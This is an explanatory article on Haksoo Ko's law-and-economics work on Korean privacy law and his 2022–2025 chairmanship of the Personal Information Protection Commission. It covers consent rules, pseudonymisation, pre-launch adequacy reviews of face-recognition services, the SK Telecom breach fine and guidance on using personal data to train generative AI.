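# Ko Hak-soo: AI governance scholarship and the chairmanship of Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission

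## Ko Hak-soo's academic work and the office Ko took over

Ko Hak-soo, who publishes in English as Haksoo Ko, is a South Korean scholar of law and economics at Seoul National University. From October 2022 to October 2025, Ko chaired the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's data protection authority. The PIPC enforces the country's general privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), which dates from 2011. Ko's term began a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the commission had to work out how PIPA applies to generative AI. Ko had already spent years writing about PIPA, often critically.

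Ko studied economics at Seoul National University, earned a law degree and an economics doctorate at Columbia University, and practised law in New York and Seoul, according to *Haksoo Ko*, a profile by the Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank where Ko is now a senior fellow. At Seoul National University, Ko co-directed the SNU AI Policy Initiative and was associate director of the SNU AI Institute. Ko was a law professor from 2010 and president of the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law from 2020, according to the PIPC's list of Ko's posts, *Ko, Haksoo*. Ko had also advised the government, on medical data from 2018 and as head of a legal task force under a presidential committee on the "fourth industrial revolution" from 2021.

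President Yoon Suk-yeol appointed Ko to the PIPC on 6 October 2022, as Lee reported in *President Yoon Appoints Seoul National University Professor Ko Hak-su* (2022). Ko took leave from the law school and returned after the term. The presidential office named Song Kyunghee as the next chair on 2 October 2025, according to Asia Economy.

### The economics of a consent rule

Law and economics starts from the idea that people and firms respond to legal rules much as they respond to prices. *법경제학 연구* (*Research in Law and Economics*, 2008), a Korean survey of the field, defines it as the discipline that predicts those responses and offers guidance for evaluating them. Much of the survey builds on the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining costs nothing, a right ends up with whoever values it most, no matter who held it first. In practice bargaining does cost something, so it matters a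 good deal whom the law gives the right to.

Privacy fits this scheme fairly well. A consent rule gives the right to the individual and requires the company to ask for it. Sangchul Park, later a co-author of Ko's, took the idea furthest in *Reforming Data Protection Law* (2018). Park treats data ownership as a person's ability to trade data for a benefit, such as a free service, and to take the data back by giving up that benefit. On this view, the law should respect such choices and make them easy to carry out.

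The following example is invented and is not Ko's. A retailer holds the purchase records of 100,000 customers and wants to reuse them to forecast demand. The reuse is worth 1,000 won per record. It would not harm 95,000 of the customers, but the other 5,000 would each lose privacy they value at 5,000 won. Under a consent rule, those 5,000 would refuse, but the retailer would have to contact every customer and every customer would have to read the notice, at a combined cost of 600 won per customer.

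| Million won | No consent rule | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the reuse | 100 | 95 |
| Privacy harm | 25 | 0 |
| Cost of asking | 0 | 60 |
| Net gain | 75 | 35 |

The rule prevents 25 million won of harm and gives up 5 million won of value, for a benefit of 20 million won, but it costs 60 million won to run. The retailer and its customers are therefore better off overall without it, although the 5,000 objectors are worse off unless somebody compensates them.

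The result reverses if the records are medical and each objector would lose 20,000 won. The harm without consent then reaches 100 million won and cancels the whole value of the reuse, while the consent rule still leaves a gain of 35 million won. In the original version, the rule also pays for itself once asking costs less than 200 won per customer. These results assume that people read what they agree to, because the rule costs the same but protects nobody if the objectors click "agree" without reading.

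### Korean privacy law as Ko described it

*Structure and Enforcement of Data Privacy Law in South Korea* (Ko, Leitner and colleagues, 2016), a working paper that became a journal article in 2017, is more or less about whether the benefits of Korea's consent rules outweighed their drawbacks. Ko and his colleagues wanted to describe the law in practice as well as on paper. They compared Korea with other jurisdictions on four points: which institutions police privacy, what kinds of harm the courts recognise, how enforcement works, and how technology itself regulates behaviour.

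Their evidence consists of statutes and court cases. They concede that useful data on legal practice are rarely available, so their claims about the law's economic effects are informed judgement rather than measurement. Ko, who later regulated large technology companies, also acknowledged support from Google's research awards programme.

On paper, the regime was one of the strictest in the world. A company had to give notice and obtain consent before collecting personal data. It needed separate consent for sensitive data, such as health or political views, and again for identity numbers. It also needed consent to pass data to a third party, and separate consent to send it abroad.

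PIPA allowed a few other legal bases, or lawful grounds for using personal data. One was legitimate interest, which permits use without consent when the data user's justified interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. Ko and colleagues observed that some of these exceptions seemed to be rarely used. It was unclear what "legitimate interest" meant or who had the authority to decide on it. Legitimate interest later became central to the rules on AI training.

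Almost all of this strictness applies at the moment of consent. Once a company had valid consent, it could collect sensitive data, share data and send it abroad, and regulators had little room to intervene. A prize draw run by the retail chain Home Plus shows the weakness of this approach. The company sold entrants' contact details to insurers for marketing. The entry form asked for consent, but in print so small that critics called it practically illegible. The competition authority fined the company over its standard-form contract, prosecutors brought criminal charges under PIPA, and customers sued for damages, but it was still unclear what a valid form would have looked like.

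Victims of data breaches seldom recovered much. Hackers broke into the shopping site Auction in 2008 and took data on more than 10 million users, of whom about 146,600 sued. The Supreme Court found that the company had taken reasonable precautions and owed nothing. In another case, an employee of a subsidiary of the oil retailer GS Caltex copied the membership database to sell it. The court awarded no damages because the scheme came to light before any outsider received the data. When lower courts did award damages, they granted around 100,000 to 300,000 won per person, or roughly 80 to 250 US dollars.

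The legislature had tried to fix this after a huge leak of credit card data in 2014. It let victims claim up to 3 million won without proving their actual loss, and raised the maximum administrative fines in several statutes to 3% of the relevant sales revenue. Ko and colleagues could not yet see any effect.

They concluded that Korea's law might be holding back data businesses without giving people better protection or even bringing the use of their data closer to what they wanted. They asked for clear guidance on valid consent and more consistent enforcement. The cases give decent support to the claim about protection, but the claim about lost business is weaker. Its main evidence is that Korea had virtually no data brokers, firms that buy and resell personal data, and a privacy advocate could reasonably count that as the law's greatest success.

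Korean constitutional law also provides an objection to the whole economic approach. In a 2005 ruling on the state's collection of fingerprints from nearly all adults, the Constitutional Court derived a right to "information self-determination" from the constitutional rights to private life and dignity, and it reaffirmed that right in 2015. Ko and colleagues themselves attribute PIPA's emphasis on consent to this right. If control over one's data is a fundamental right, a net gain of 40 million won, as in the retailer example, does not settle whether a company may use data without consent. The gain is at most one consideration in deciding how far the right extends.

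### What counts as personal data

All these duties apply only to personal data, so their scope depends on how the law defines it. PIPA covers information about a living person that identifies that person, either directly or when someone can "easily combine" it with other information. Two lower courts read the second part very broadly.

The earlier case, from 2011, concerned a stock-price app that collected the serial numbers of users' phones and SIM cards. These numbers identify a device. To link them to names, the developer would have needed the mobile carriers' subscriber records, which it had no realistic legal way of obtaining. The court still held that the numbers were personal data, because matching them would be easy if the developer somehow had the records.

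In 2013 another court decided that the last four digits of a mobile number are also personal data. Ko and colleagues pointed out that those digits alone leave about 10,000 possible numbers, though an acquaintance with the number in a phone directory could identify the person at once. They warned that the courts' reasoning, applied consistently, would turn virtually any information related to individuals into personal data.

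A 2020 amendment narrowed the test. Whether someone can easily combine two pieces of information now depends on a reasonable assessment of the time, cost and technology involved, including the chance of obtaining the other piece. This makes the reasoning in the app case hard to sustain. It also makes the definition depend on context, so the same data may be personal for one company but not for another.

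### Rules, standards and de-identified data

Removing identities is an obvious way to use data about people without the burden of obtaining their consent. The Korean government tried this in 2016 with guidelines from several agencies that relied heavily on a statistical test called k-anonymity. A table passes the test if every person in it shares the same combination of revealing attributes, such as age band, sex and district, with at least k − 1 others. When k is 5, those attributes alone cannot narrow a record down to fewer than five people.

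Ko and Lee (2017), in *Rule or Standard*, argued that the government should have chosen a standard instead of a rule. In legal theory, a rule fixes the required conduct in advance, while a standard states a general duty and leaves its application to the circumstances. Ko and Lee compared k-anonymity to a single speed limit for every road, whatever the traffic, the hour or the number of lanes, and a standard to an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. They accepted that a rule is simpler and easier to follow, but recommended a standard under which the precautions depend on the risk of re-identification.

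A fixed k can be too lax or too strict. If all five people in a group have the same illness, a neighbour who knows that one of them is in the table learns that person's diagnosis anyway. But a dataset that three researchers can open only on a locked computer may be safe with a lower k, and the rule would still forbid it.

A flexible standard leaves companies to guess what "reasonable" means. This is hard to reconcile with the 2016 paper, in which Ko and colleagues complained that Korean law gave companies no clear and predictable standards. A company that cannot tell whether its precautions are adequate may well decide not to use the data, which is the outcome Ko wanted to avoid. Somebody therefore needs to explain the standard, preferably before the company has spent its money. As chair, Ko would argue that privacy and innovation are compatible, and guidance and advance review were a large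 part of that argument.

*How to de-identify personal data in South Korea* (Ko and Park, 2020) traces the legislature's change to the law on de-identification in early 2020. The amended law lets organisations process pseudonymised data without consent for archiving, scientific research or statistics. Pseudonymised data is personal data altered so that nobody can identify the person without additional information, such as a hospital file with codes in place of names and the key stored separately. Ko and Park saw the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as the amendment's main inspiration.

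They singled out one feature as unique to Korea. When two organisations want to link their pseudonymised datasets, a designated agency combines them. The concern behind such a scheme is that linked data is more revealing as well as more valuable. Hospital and insurance records may each be hard to trace to a person separately but easy to trace once combined.

For certain purposes, the 2020 law removes the burden of asking for consent described in the retailer example and relies on technical measures to limit the harm. But people who object can no longer block the use of their data for those purposes. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on how well pseudonymisation prevents re-identification and how broadly officials and courts interpret "scientific research".

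Ko was also interested in discrimination by AI. A newspaper column he wrote in January 2020 had a headline to the effect that AI learns discrimination and prejudice from humans. For example, a model trained on past loan decisions will tend to reproduce any bias the loan officers had, even if nobody programs it to do so. A rejected applicant has little chance of noticing this without some explanation of the decision, which privacy law has since begun to help applicants get.

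### The commission and its powers

The PIPC that Ko described in 2016 was weak. It could deliberate, make recommendations and report to the National Assembly, but it could not investigate or impose fines. The Ministry of the Interior handled most enforcement under PIPA, and its privacy bureau had four divisions, while the entire PIPC had three. The Korea Communications Commission enforced a separate statute for online services, and the financial regulators had their own law on credit data. Prosecutors and police often acted before any of these regulators. Ko and colleagues noted that no single body coordinated enforcement.

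The 2020 amendments made the PIPC the central privacy authority under the Prime Minister's Office, as the law firm Shin & Kim noted. It became a central administrative agency that August, and Ko was its second chair in that form, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea strives to set global standards for data protection* (2023). The European Commission (2022) also concluded that Korea protects personal data adequately, which allows companies to send data there from the EU without asking each person for permission. The European Commission considers whether the foreign system as a whole, including supervision and enforcement, delivers the required protection, and does not require a copy of EU law.

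A further amendment followed in 2023, during Ko's first year. The main changes listed by DataGuidance include common rules for online and offline businesses, new rules on sending data abroad, revised penalties and rights over automated decisions. The common rules ended a division that the 2016 paper had described at length. Under the new rights, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision made by a fully automated system, such as an AI system's rejection of a loan application, and can in some circumstances refuse a decision that seriously affects their rights or duties.

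The PIPC's lightest response to a suspected problem is a preliminary fact-finding review, a quick examination of a service or a whole sector without a formal investigation. If the PIPC finds a breach, it can issue a corrective recommendation, which is a request to fix it. The company can refuse, but once it accepts, the recommendation has the force of a binding order. For more serious or contested cases, the PIPC can investigate formally, order corrections and impose a fine.

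The recommendation is useful for a new technology because it can change a service in weeks, while a contested case might take years. It also has a drawback familiar from the 2016 paper. A company that accepts a recommendation has no reason to go to court, so judges get fewer chances to interpret the law, and other companies have to rely on the regulator's reading. Under Ko, the commission issued recommendations to the Chinese AI service DeepSeek, among others.

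Ko held two international posts alongside the chairmanship. In October 2023 the United Nations chose Ko for its new advisory body on AI, a group of 39 experts. The body's task included making recommendations on setting up an international organisation for AI governance, according to Asia Economy's *UN Appoints Go Hak-su, Chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission* (2023). Ko served on it until 2024. From 2023 to 2025 Ko also sat on the executive committee of the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide forum of data protection authorities.

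## Principle-based regulation and advance review of new AI services

In 2017 Ko had argued for flexible standards over fixed rules, but such standards left companies to guess what was required. As chair of the PIPC, Ko wanted companies to be able to ask what a standard required before they launched a service. After leaving office, Ko defended this approach in *Innovation and Data Privacy Are Not Natural Enemies*, a 2026 essay for the Future of Privacy Forum. People had repeatedly asked whether Ko was a genuine data protectionist or a supporter of unhindered data use, and Ko's answer is that a country does not have to choose between protecting data and using it.

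### The compatibility argument

Ko does not number the steps, but the argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. What holds companies back is often uncertainty about whether a new use of data is lawful, rather than privacy protection itself.
2. AI changes too unpredictably for detailed rules, which would soon be too rigid.
3. General principles avoid that problem but are too vague for a company to act on.
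4. A regulator can supply the missing detail through guidance and case-by-case review, and can require safeguards in return.

Conclusion: good institutions can reduce uncertainty without lowering protection, so privacy and innovation are compatible.

Ko attributes legal uncertainty to how companies build AI systems. They gather large amounts of unstructured data, such as text and video, combine several models, and keep modifying the result. PIPA requires a company to use data only for a stated purpose and to collect no more than it needs, but it is hard to say what either duty means for a model with hundreds of possible uses. A company that guesses wrong may find out only when the PIPC investigates after launch. Ko describes the remedy as lowering the "transaction costs" of innovation, a term used in the Coase theorem.

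In an AI policy plan of August 2023, the PIPC committed to principle-based regulation, which relies on general standards and explains them through guidance. Ko writes that the commission considered this inevitable because nobody could predict how the technology would develop. This is roughly the speed-limit argument of 2017, with the added difficulty that the technology keeps changing. Ko concedes that principles lack specificity, and says the PIPC therefore had to publish a series of guidelines.

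Whether all this leaves protection intact depends on how protection is defined. Ko treats it as the management of risk. In his view, zero risk is unrealistic, so a company should apply safeguards in proportion to the risk, reassess them periodically, and use several layers, assuming each has holes. The constitutional objection to the economic approach applies here too, because even when the risk is tiny, the person concerned has not necessarily given permission.

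In office, Ko also presented the approach as a middle way between those of the EU and the United States. *South Korea strives to set global standards for data protection* (Jie, 2023) reported his view that the EU regulates AI comprehensively and by risk, while the United States has a decentralised approach that focuses on specific applications. Ko thought Korea needed its own strategy because it has large technology companies, such as Naver and Kakao, and one of the world's highest concentrations of growing AI firms. He said the PIPC was "willing to reflect industry-wide voices more than the EU". These reasons explain why Korea might want different rules, but they do not show that those rules would protect people equally well.

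### Ways to get an answer in advance

The PIPC offers four main instruments to organisations that want legal certainty before they act. They are easy to confuse because each gives an organisation some kind of assurance in return for safeguards.

| Instrument | Who starts it | What the organisation gives | What it gets | What binds the PIPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior adequacy review | A company planning a service | A full plan with safeguards, and later proof that it follows the plan | Confirmation that the plan satisfies PIPA | Its decision, as long as the company carries out the plan |
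| No-action letter | An organisation with a specific proposal | The facts, and a commitment to stated conditions | A statement that the PIPC will not start enforcement | The letter, for those facts and conditions only |
| Regulatory sandbox | An organisation planning an experiment | Safeguards that meet the regulators' conditions | Temporary permission for a use that the ordinary rules obstruct | The terms of the permission, until it expires |
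| Personal Data Innovation Zone | An organisation with a secure research facility | Strict technical and procedural controls | More freedom for research inside the facility | The designation, while the facility meets its conditions |

In a prior adequacy review, the PIPC decides what PIPA already requires of a planned service. A sandbox differs mainly in that it relaxes the law, letting an organisation do something for a limited time that would otherwise be unlawful or impractical. Ko gives the example of video used to train self-driving cars and delivery robots. Blurring every passer-by would be extremely cumbersome, so the PIPC allowed developers to use the original footage under conditions such as strict access control.

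The prior adequacy review is the instrument most closely associated with Ko. The PIPC began a pilot in October 2023 and issued operating rules in March 2024. A company that carries out the agreed plan faces no adverse action, according to ZDNet Korea's *개보위, 사전적정성 검토 서비스 보호조치 이행 점검* (2026), a report on a later inspection. This assurance covers only the service that the company submitted. It also rests on the PIPC's reading of the law, and a court could presumably read the law differently if a customer sued.

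The no-action letter is a much simpler procedure that the PIPC adapted from financial regulation. Preparations began earlier, but the PIPC introduced it only in November 2025, after Ko had left. The first letter, in December, went to an international research project using pseudonymised health data of deceased patients. This was probably a fairly low-risk first case, because PIPA covers only information about living people.

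Innovation Zones are for research with high-quality data over a longer period. Researchers there can keep data for up to five years, possibly longer with an extension, and reuse it instead of destroying it after one project. Reviewers can check a sample rather than the whole dataset to see whether the pseudonymisation is adequate. Ko counts seven organisations with this status, including Statistics Korea and the Korea National Cancer Center.

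In all four cases the organisation approaches the PIPC, but the PIPC starts a preliminary fact-finding review on its own initiative and chooses which service or sector to examine.

### Matching faces in Meta's advertisements

Fraudsters often use photographs of celebrities to advertise fake investments. Meta wanted to find these advertisements on Facebook by facial recognition, and applied for a prior adequacy review before launching the service in Korea. The PIPC approved the plan on 28 May 2025. Asia Economy's *Stop Celebrity Impersonation Ads* describes how it works:

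1. A celebrity gives separate consent. Meta extracts a set of numbers describing the celebrity's face and stores them until the celebrity withdraws consent.
2. When Meta suspects an advertisement or account of impersonation, it extracts the same kind of numbers from the faces in it.
3. Meta compares the two sets once and immediately deletes the numbers from the suspect image.
4. If they match, Meta can block the advertisement or account, with human review and an objection procedure where necessary.

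The celebrities pose less legal difficulty because they have agreed, but a suspect image may show an unrelated person who has not. Biometric data is sensitive data under PIPA, which normally requires separate consent. Meta cannot ask that person for consent without knowing who they are, and identifying them would require more facial recognition. If the law required consent for every face, Meta could not run the service.

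Ko writes that the PIPC resolved the issue "in part" by considering what one can call the "temporary embedding" of images. An embedding is a set of numbers that a model computes from a picture, and two pictures of the same face give similar numbers. Ko does not explain why this mattered legally, but the risk-based approach suggests a reason. Most of the danger in a facial embedding comes later, when someone leaks it, links it to a name or uses it to track the person. If Meta deletes the embedding after a single comparison, it has nothing to leak or reuse. It has learned only that an unrelated person's face does not belong to a registered celebrity.

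A strict reader of PIPA could argue that extracting the numbers already counts as processing, however briefly they exist. The solution also works only if Meta deletes them, so the PIPC required server logs as evidence. Meta also had to tell users that it might process their advertising images or public profile photographs in this way.

### Paying by face

Viva Republica's financial app, Toss, has a service now called FacePay that lets customers pay in shops by looking at a terminal, once they have proved their identity with an official document. The PIPC approved the service on 27 March 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted preliminary adequacy decision on face payment service*. Ten months later, the PIPC clarified that it had never reviewed "Face Pass", another Toss service, which checks faces at the entrance to events to prevent ticket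 touting.

Just before leaving office, Ko told Asia Economy that companies had been able to deal with privacy concerns by processing facial images in real time without storing them in a database (*Goh Haksoo, Chairperson of the Personal Information Protection Commission*, 2025). The interview cites Toss and Meta as examples. The claim needs some qualification for Toss, because a terminal can recognise a customer only by comparing the face with something on record, and Toss says that it encrypts and manages the data and uses it with consent. The two accounts are consistent if Toss discards the pictures and keeps only numerical templates. But those templates would still be biometric data, and customers cannot change their faces after a leak as they would a password.

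The legal basis in the Toss case is therefore mainly consent, and discarding the pictures limits the damage if something goes wrong. Deletion is the only safeguard for an unrelated person who appears in one of Meta's suspect images. Before the launch, Bizhankook's *Even Shinhan Card and Naver Couldn't Do It* reported that Jeon Chang-bae, chair of the International Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, had urged companies to minimise the chance of leaks and to develop ways of detecting forged faces.

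The same article gives some reason to doubt that legal uncertainty was the main obstacle. Shinhan Card began testing face payment in 2019, and Naver introduced it on a university campus in 2024, but neither got much further. People in the industry blamed the difficulty of getting terminals into shops, customers' reluctance to hand over facial data, and worries about security. Toss had an advantage unrelated to privacy law, since a subsidiary had already signed up more than 30,000 merchants for its payment terminals, which had built-in cameras. Approval may still have helped reassure reluctant customers, and Toss advertises FacePay as the only face payment service to have gone through the review.

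### What fifteen reviews can show

By the end of Ko's term, the PIPC had completed 15 prior adequacy reviews in about two years, roughly one every seven weeks. Seven of the services had launched or were in testing, according to Asia Economy's interview. MLex's *South Korea's PIPC says companies credit pre-launch reviews with cutting legal uncertainty* (2025) summarises a PIPC statement that all seven had launched and passed follow-up checks. The total reached 20 by May 2026, so the pace hardly changed after Ko left.

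These numbers show that companies will use the procedure voluntarily and that some reviewed services reach the market. The effect of the review is much harder to determine. Some of the seven might have launched anyway, with weaker safeguards or the same ones. Measuring the effect would require comparing them with similar services that skipped the review, and knowing how many companies gave up because of it. A count of approvals also does not measure how often people's data leaked or how many people objected to its use.

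The PIPC has since gathered somewhat better evidence by inspecting six launched services, including those of Toss and Meta, through documents and site visits between March and November 2026. All six had implemented the main safeguards they had agreed to, ZDNet Korea reported. One operator also decided during the inspection to cut the retention period for important personal data by more than 75%. But the PIPC was checking its own programme, and it chose the six services by their number of users and stage of operation. Its findings show that the companies kept their commitments, but do not establish whether those commitments were sufficient.

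### Objections to advance review

According to MLex, many of the companies that went through the process wanted the PIPC to disclose more anonymised precedents. If the PIPC explains the law privately to one company, its competitors remain uncertain, and outsiders cannot judge whether the explanation was right. The PIPC replied that it would publish summaries of the reviews. This seems to me the easiest of these problems to fix, but publication would also give companies something close to detailed rules. For example, they would learn that the PIPC accepted one kind of face matching because it involved a single comparison followed by immediate deletion. Ko's case against fixing such rules in advance still holds, but the reviews are likely to produce more of them over time.

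Ko attributes another objection to privacy advocates, who may see innovation policy as deregulation in disguise when officials demand safeguards without making them work in practice. Ko replies that a review is an exchange in which the company accepts concrete safeguards and future audits. The regulator also learns how the technology works. This reasonably answers the charge that the regulator gives companies something for nothing, but not the worry that it is too close to them. In Ko's description, only the company and the PIPC take part in a review. The people whose faces or records are at stake are represented only by the regulator, which also wants companies to keep using the programme.

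Ko also says regulators should signal consistently that they will not use information from these procedures against participating companies. Without such a promise, few companies would be frank. Ko does not say what the PIPC should do if a company reveals a serious existing breach during a procedure.

Small firms may also be less able to afford to take part. The publicly named participants include Meta, Kakao, Naver, SK Telecom and Toss, all of which can pay lawyers to prepare a detailed plan. The PIPC acknowledged a version of this problem while Ko was still chair, in its plan for 2025. The plan noted complaints of legal uncertainty in applying principle-based regulation to new technologies and promised more specific standards for small firms, as described in Shin & Kim's *『2025년 개인정보보호위원회 주요 정책 추진계획』 발표 및 시사점* (2025). The complaints came more than a year after the PIPC adopted the approach,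 which suggests principles and guidance had not yet removed the uncertainty Ko saw as the main obstacle.

The PIPC's capacity for advance review is also limited. It had 172 employees in late 2023, according to Lee (2023), *South Korea's privacy chief reflects on a year of transformation*. At one review every seven weeks, only a tiny share of Korean companies will get an individual answer, and nearly all the rest will have to rely on published guidance. When the PIPC surveyed six participating companies in October 2026, all of them said the review had reduced uncertainty, but the responses also included a comment that requests for major changes could affect launch dates.

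### SK Telecom and the role of penalties

Companies can decline a voluntary review, so their decision depends partly on what happens to those that decline. In another invented example, a review costs 300 million won in staff time, delay and extra safeguards, and a company that skips it has a 2% chance of being fined. The expected loss from skipping is 100 million won if the fine is 5 billion won, which makes skipping cheaper, but it rises to 400 million won if the fine is 20 billion won, which makes the review worthwhile.

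Meta's history is consistent with this pattern. The PIPC fined Meta 30.8 billion won in 2022 for collecting data without consent, and in November 2024 found that it had collected sensitive information such as users' religious and political views. Meta then applied for a review of its face matching before launch. It may have had other reasons for applying, and one company is limited evidence.

On 28 August 2025 Ko announced the largest penalty of his term, a fine of 134.8 billion won (about 97 million US dollars) against SK Telecom, the country's biggest mobile operator. Hackers had taken data on more than 23 million customers, about half the population. The fine was almost twice the previous record, 69.2 billion won against Google in 2022, according to Total Telecom's *Korean regulator hits SKT with $97m fine over data breach*. The intrusion dated back to June 2022, but the company reported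 it only in April 2025. In setting the fine, the PIPC considered the company's large revenue, the seriousness of its security failures and their direct role in causing the leak. It also ordered the company to put its chief privacy officer in charge of all personal data.

Observers disagreed about whether the fine was too high or too low. The Korea Times' *SK Telecom fined $97 mil. over April data breach* (2025) pointed to questions about consistency, because the amount far exceeded earlier penalties. TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach* described the fine as tiny compared with the company's other costs, lost revenue and damaged reputation. If TelecomTV is right, the risk of those losses should have been a stronger deterrent than the risk of a fine, but it evidently was not enough to prevent the breach.

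The case also shows a limit of Ko's argument. According to Ko, records showed that a junior employee at SK Telecom had reported the vulnerability for years while senior managers made no decision. Uncertainty about the law did not cause this delay. Advance review can help a company that wants to know its duties, but it does little when a company neglects duties it already has. SK Telecom has used advance review for virtual phone numbers in public surveys, but a review of one service does not cover the security of the whole network.

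Cooperation probably depends on credible penalties, although heavier penalties can also make companies more afraid to talk to the regulator. Ko wanted both cooperation and credible penalties. He told Asia Economy that companies may cut their security spending as long as no major breach occurs, so it is necessary to sound an alarm. The newspaper put Korean companies' spending on information security at 6.1% of their IT investment as of December 2023, compared with 11.6% in the United States, and reported that the PIPC was considering higher fines for repeated breaches.

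### The prevention bureau and the changes of 2026

As he left office, Ko asked for a "Prevention Bureau" inside the PIPC. Budget and organisational limits meant that several departments shared prevention work, and Ko wanted one office to take it over. The bureau would reduce legal uncertainty for companies planning new services and help prevent breaches.

In December 2025, when Ko's successor, Song Kyunghee, chaired the PIPC, the government approved a new senior director post and a seven-member division at the commission for inspections before incidents occur, according to MLex's *South Korea regulator creates privacy-incident prevention unit, expands investigator ranks* (2025). The PIPC also gained six investigators, after four years with about 31. The new division is meant to find security risks early, which covers only half of what Ko had asked for.

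In its July 2026 work plan, the PIPC again addressed the advisory side of its regulation. It intends to combine prior adequacy reviews, no-action letters and other support into a single scheme for AI developers (방, 2026, *개보위, AI개발 리스크 해소 '안심 지원 체계' 구축*). The plan also offers small firms technical help after an incident and excuses them for minor breaches if they fix the problem, but treats repeat cases more severely.

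Song presented a broader prevention plan to the cabinet on 12 May 2026. It combines risk-based inspections with stronger penalties and rewards for investment in security. On 11 September 2026, the maximum fine rose from 3% to 10% of turnover for repeated intentional or grossly negligent violations within three years, and for serious incidents affecting at least 10 million people, according to Shin & Kim. A breach as large as SK Telecom's would exceed the 10 million threshold.

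A company can also have the base amount of a fine reduced by up to 40%, according to 최 (2026), in *개보위 "예산·인력·점검 투자 입증시 과징금 최대 40% 감경*. It must prove with budgets, staffing records and system logs that it invested in protecting personal data over the previous three business years, and general spending on information security is unlikely to count. Violations committed through intent or gross negligence do not qualify, so a repeat offender facing the 10% maximum on those grounds cannot use past investment to reduce the fine.

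## When personal data may be used to build and run generative AI

The hardest question about generative AI for companies that rely on the PIPC's published guidance is which legal basis lets a developer train a model on personal data without asking each person. In 2016, Ko and colleagues found the meaning of "legitimate interest" in PIPA unclear. In 2024, with Ko as chair, the PIPC made legitimate interest the main legal basis for training on public web data. Other rules apply to data that a company gets from its users or already holds.

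| Data | Legal basis the PIPC accepts | Main condition | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data collected for training | Legitimate interest | The developer's interest clearly outweighs people's rights | Removing identifiers, obeying no-scraping notices, filtering outputs |
| What users type into an AI service | The basis for the original collection, or "additional use" | Training falls within the original purpose or has a real connection to it | Clear notice, blocking personal data in prompts, handling deletion requests |
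| Data a company already holds for another purpose | Additional use, de-identification, or a separate ground such as new consent; from March 2027 also PIPC approval | Depends on the route chosen | Pseudonymisation, access control, risk assessment |

### The 2023 policy and the review of large language models

Ko outlined the approach at a conference with foreign regulators in June 2023. He proposed safeguards for AI service providers, a move from rules to principles, and regulation that varies with risk, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Begins Discussions on AI Regulation Directions with Major Countries Worldwide*. He also insisted that companies disclose why and how they process personal data.

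The August 2023 policy turned this into a programme of work. According to Asia Business Daily's *Eliminating Personal Data Infringement While Preserving the AI Ecosystem*, it included research on privacy-enhancing technology and a model for assessing AI risks, which the PIPC would develop by 2025 using experience from regulatory sandboxes. The PIPC also planned six guidelines and discussed them with a council of 30 AI experts. The head of LG AI Research co-chaired the council, so industry had a prominent role in the drafting.

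In early 2024, before explaining how the law applied to training, the PIPC completed a preliminary fact-finding review of companies' large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ko names OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Naver among the companies that developed or deployed them. Shin & Kim counts ten operators and reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta received recommendations about training data.

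The review covered pretraining (in which a model learns from a very large body of text), further training, and the period after launch, when users enter their own data. According to PPC Land's *South Korea establishes AI privacy framework with new guidelines*, the PIPC's recommendations concerned how companies disclosed their handling of personal data, how open they were about the use of what people typed, and how people could exercise their rights.

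Ko describes the recommendations as minor and writes that the companies gained legal clarity. Neither Ko nor Shin & Kim mentions an order to stop training on web data or to delete a model, as the PIPC later demanded of Alipay. The review seems to have changed the guidance more than the models. The PIPC shared its findings with the main providers to help them choose suitable safeguards, and a few months later published its guideline on public data.

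### The legitimate-interest test for public data

The guideline appeared on 17 July 2024. Ko said then that AI was advancing exponentially but developers lacked clarity about how to train on public data lawfully and safely. The guideline covers personal data that anyone can lawfully access, such as blogs, Wikipedia, broadcasts, official disclosures and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It applies even if the person concerned did not publish the data. It does not cover private conversations or posts open only to a limited group. Foreign developers must follow the same rules if they serve people in Korea or process data in ways that affect people there.

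Shin & Kim summarises the test, which comes from Article 15(1)(6) of PIPA:

1. **Legitimate purpose.** The developer needs a lawful interest, which can be commercial and can include benefits to society. It should define the purpose as specifically as possible, for example as a model that supports medical diagnosis.
2. **Necessity.** The data must be necessary for that purpose, substantially related to it and reasonable in scope. The developer should set criteria before collecting anything and leave out irrelevant data. A diagnostic model does not need people's income or property records.
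3. **Balance.** The developer's interest must clearly outweigh the rights of the people concerned. Relevant factors include the nature of the data, how widely it was public, how the developer processes it, whether people could have foreseen the use, and what they can do about it.

A developer can pass the third step in two ways. The balance may clearly favour the developer from the start, as it might for the published names of company directors. Otherwise, the developer can add safeguards until the remaining risk is small enough. For a forum post about somebody's divorce, this might mean removing names and places before training and blocking answers about private individuals afterwards.

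The PIPC does not require every safeguard in the guideline. Companies can choose a combination, considering side effects such as weaker performance or new bias. They should still disclose in their privacy policies that they collect public data and name the main sources. The guideline makes clear that training on public data can be lawful, but, as is usual with a principle-based approach, developers still have to work out how much protection is enough. Shin & Kim expects that in most cases it will be unclear whether a company passes the test, and suggests adopting the listed safeguards and then consulting the PIPC.

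France had set criteria for training AI under legitimate interest, the legal basis the PIPC chose, and Britain was consulting on its use for web-scraped data, according to Breezeinflow's *Government Sets New Standards for Handling Public Data in AI Development*. The PIPC left the use of customers' own data for later.

### The risk model and the rules for user data

On 19 December 2024 the PIPC published the risk model it had promised in 2023. According to Shin & Kim, the four recommended steps are to identify what the AI system is for, list the privacy risks, measure them, and choose ways to reduce them. Measuring the risks means judging how likely and serious each one is, whether it is acceptable, and which to deal with first. Companies should repeat the process as the system or its uses change.

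The model is useful mainly because it ties safeguards to particular risks. For example, a language model may memorise a phone number and reproduce it. Removing duplicate pages from the training data makes this less likely, since models memorise repeated text more easily. An output filter can catch some of the numbers that are still memorised. But if a company only filters outputs, a user who gets around the filter may recover the number, because the model was still trained on it. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person, though this often reduces accuracy.

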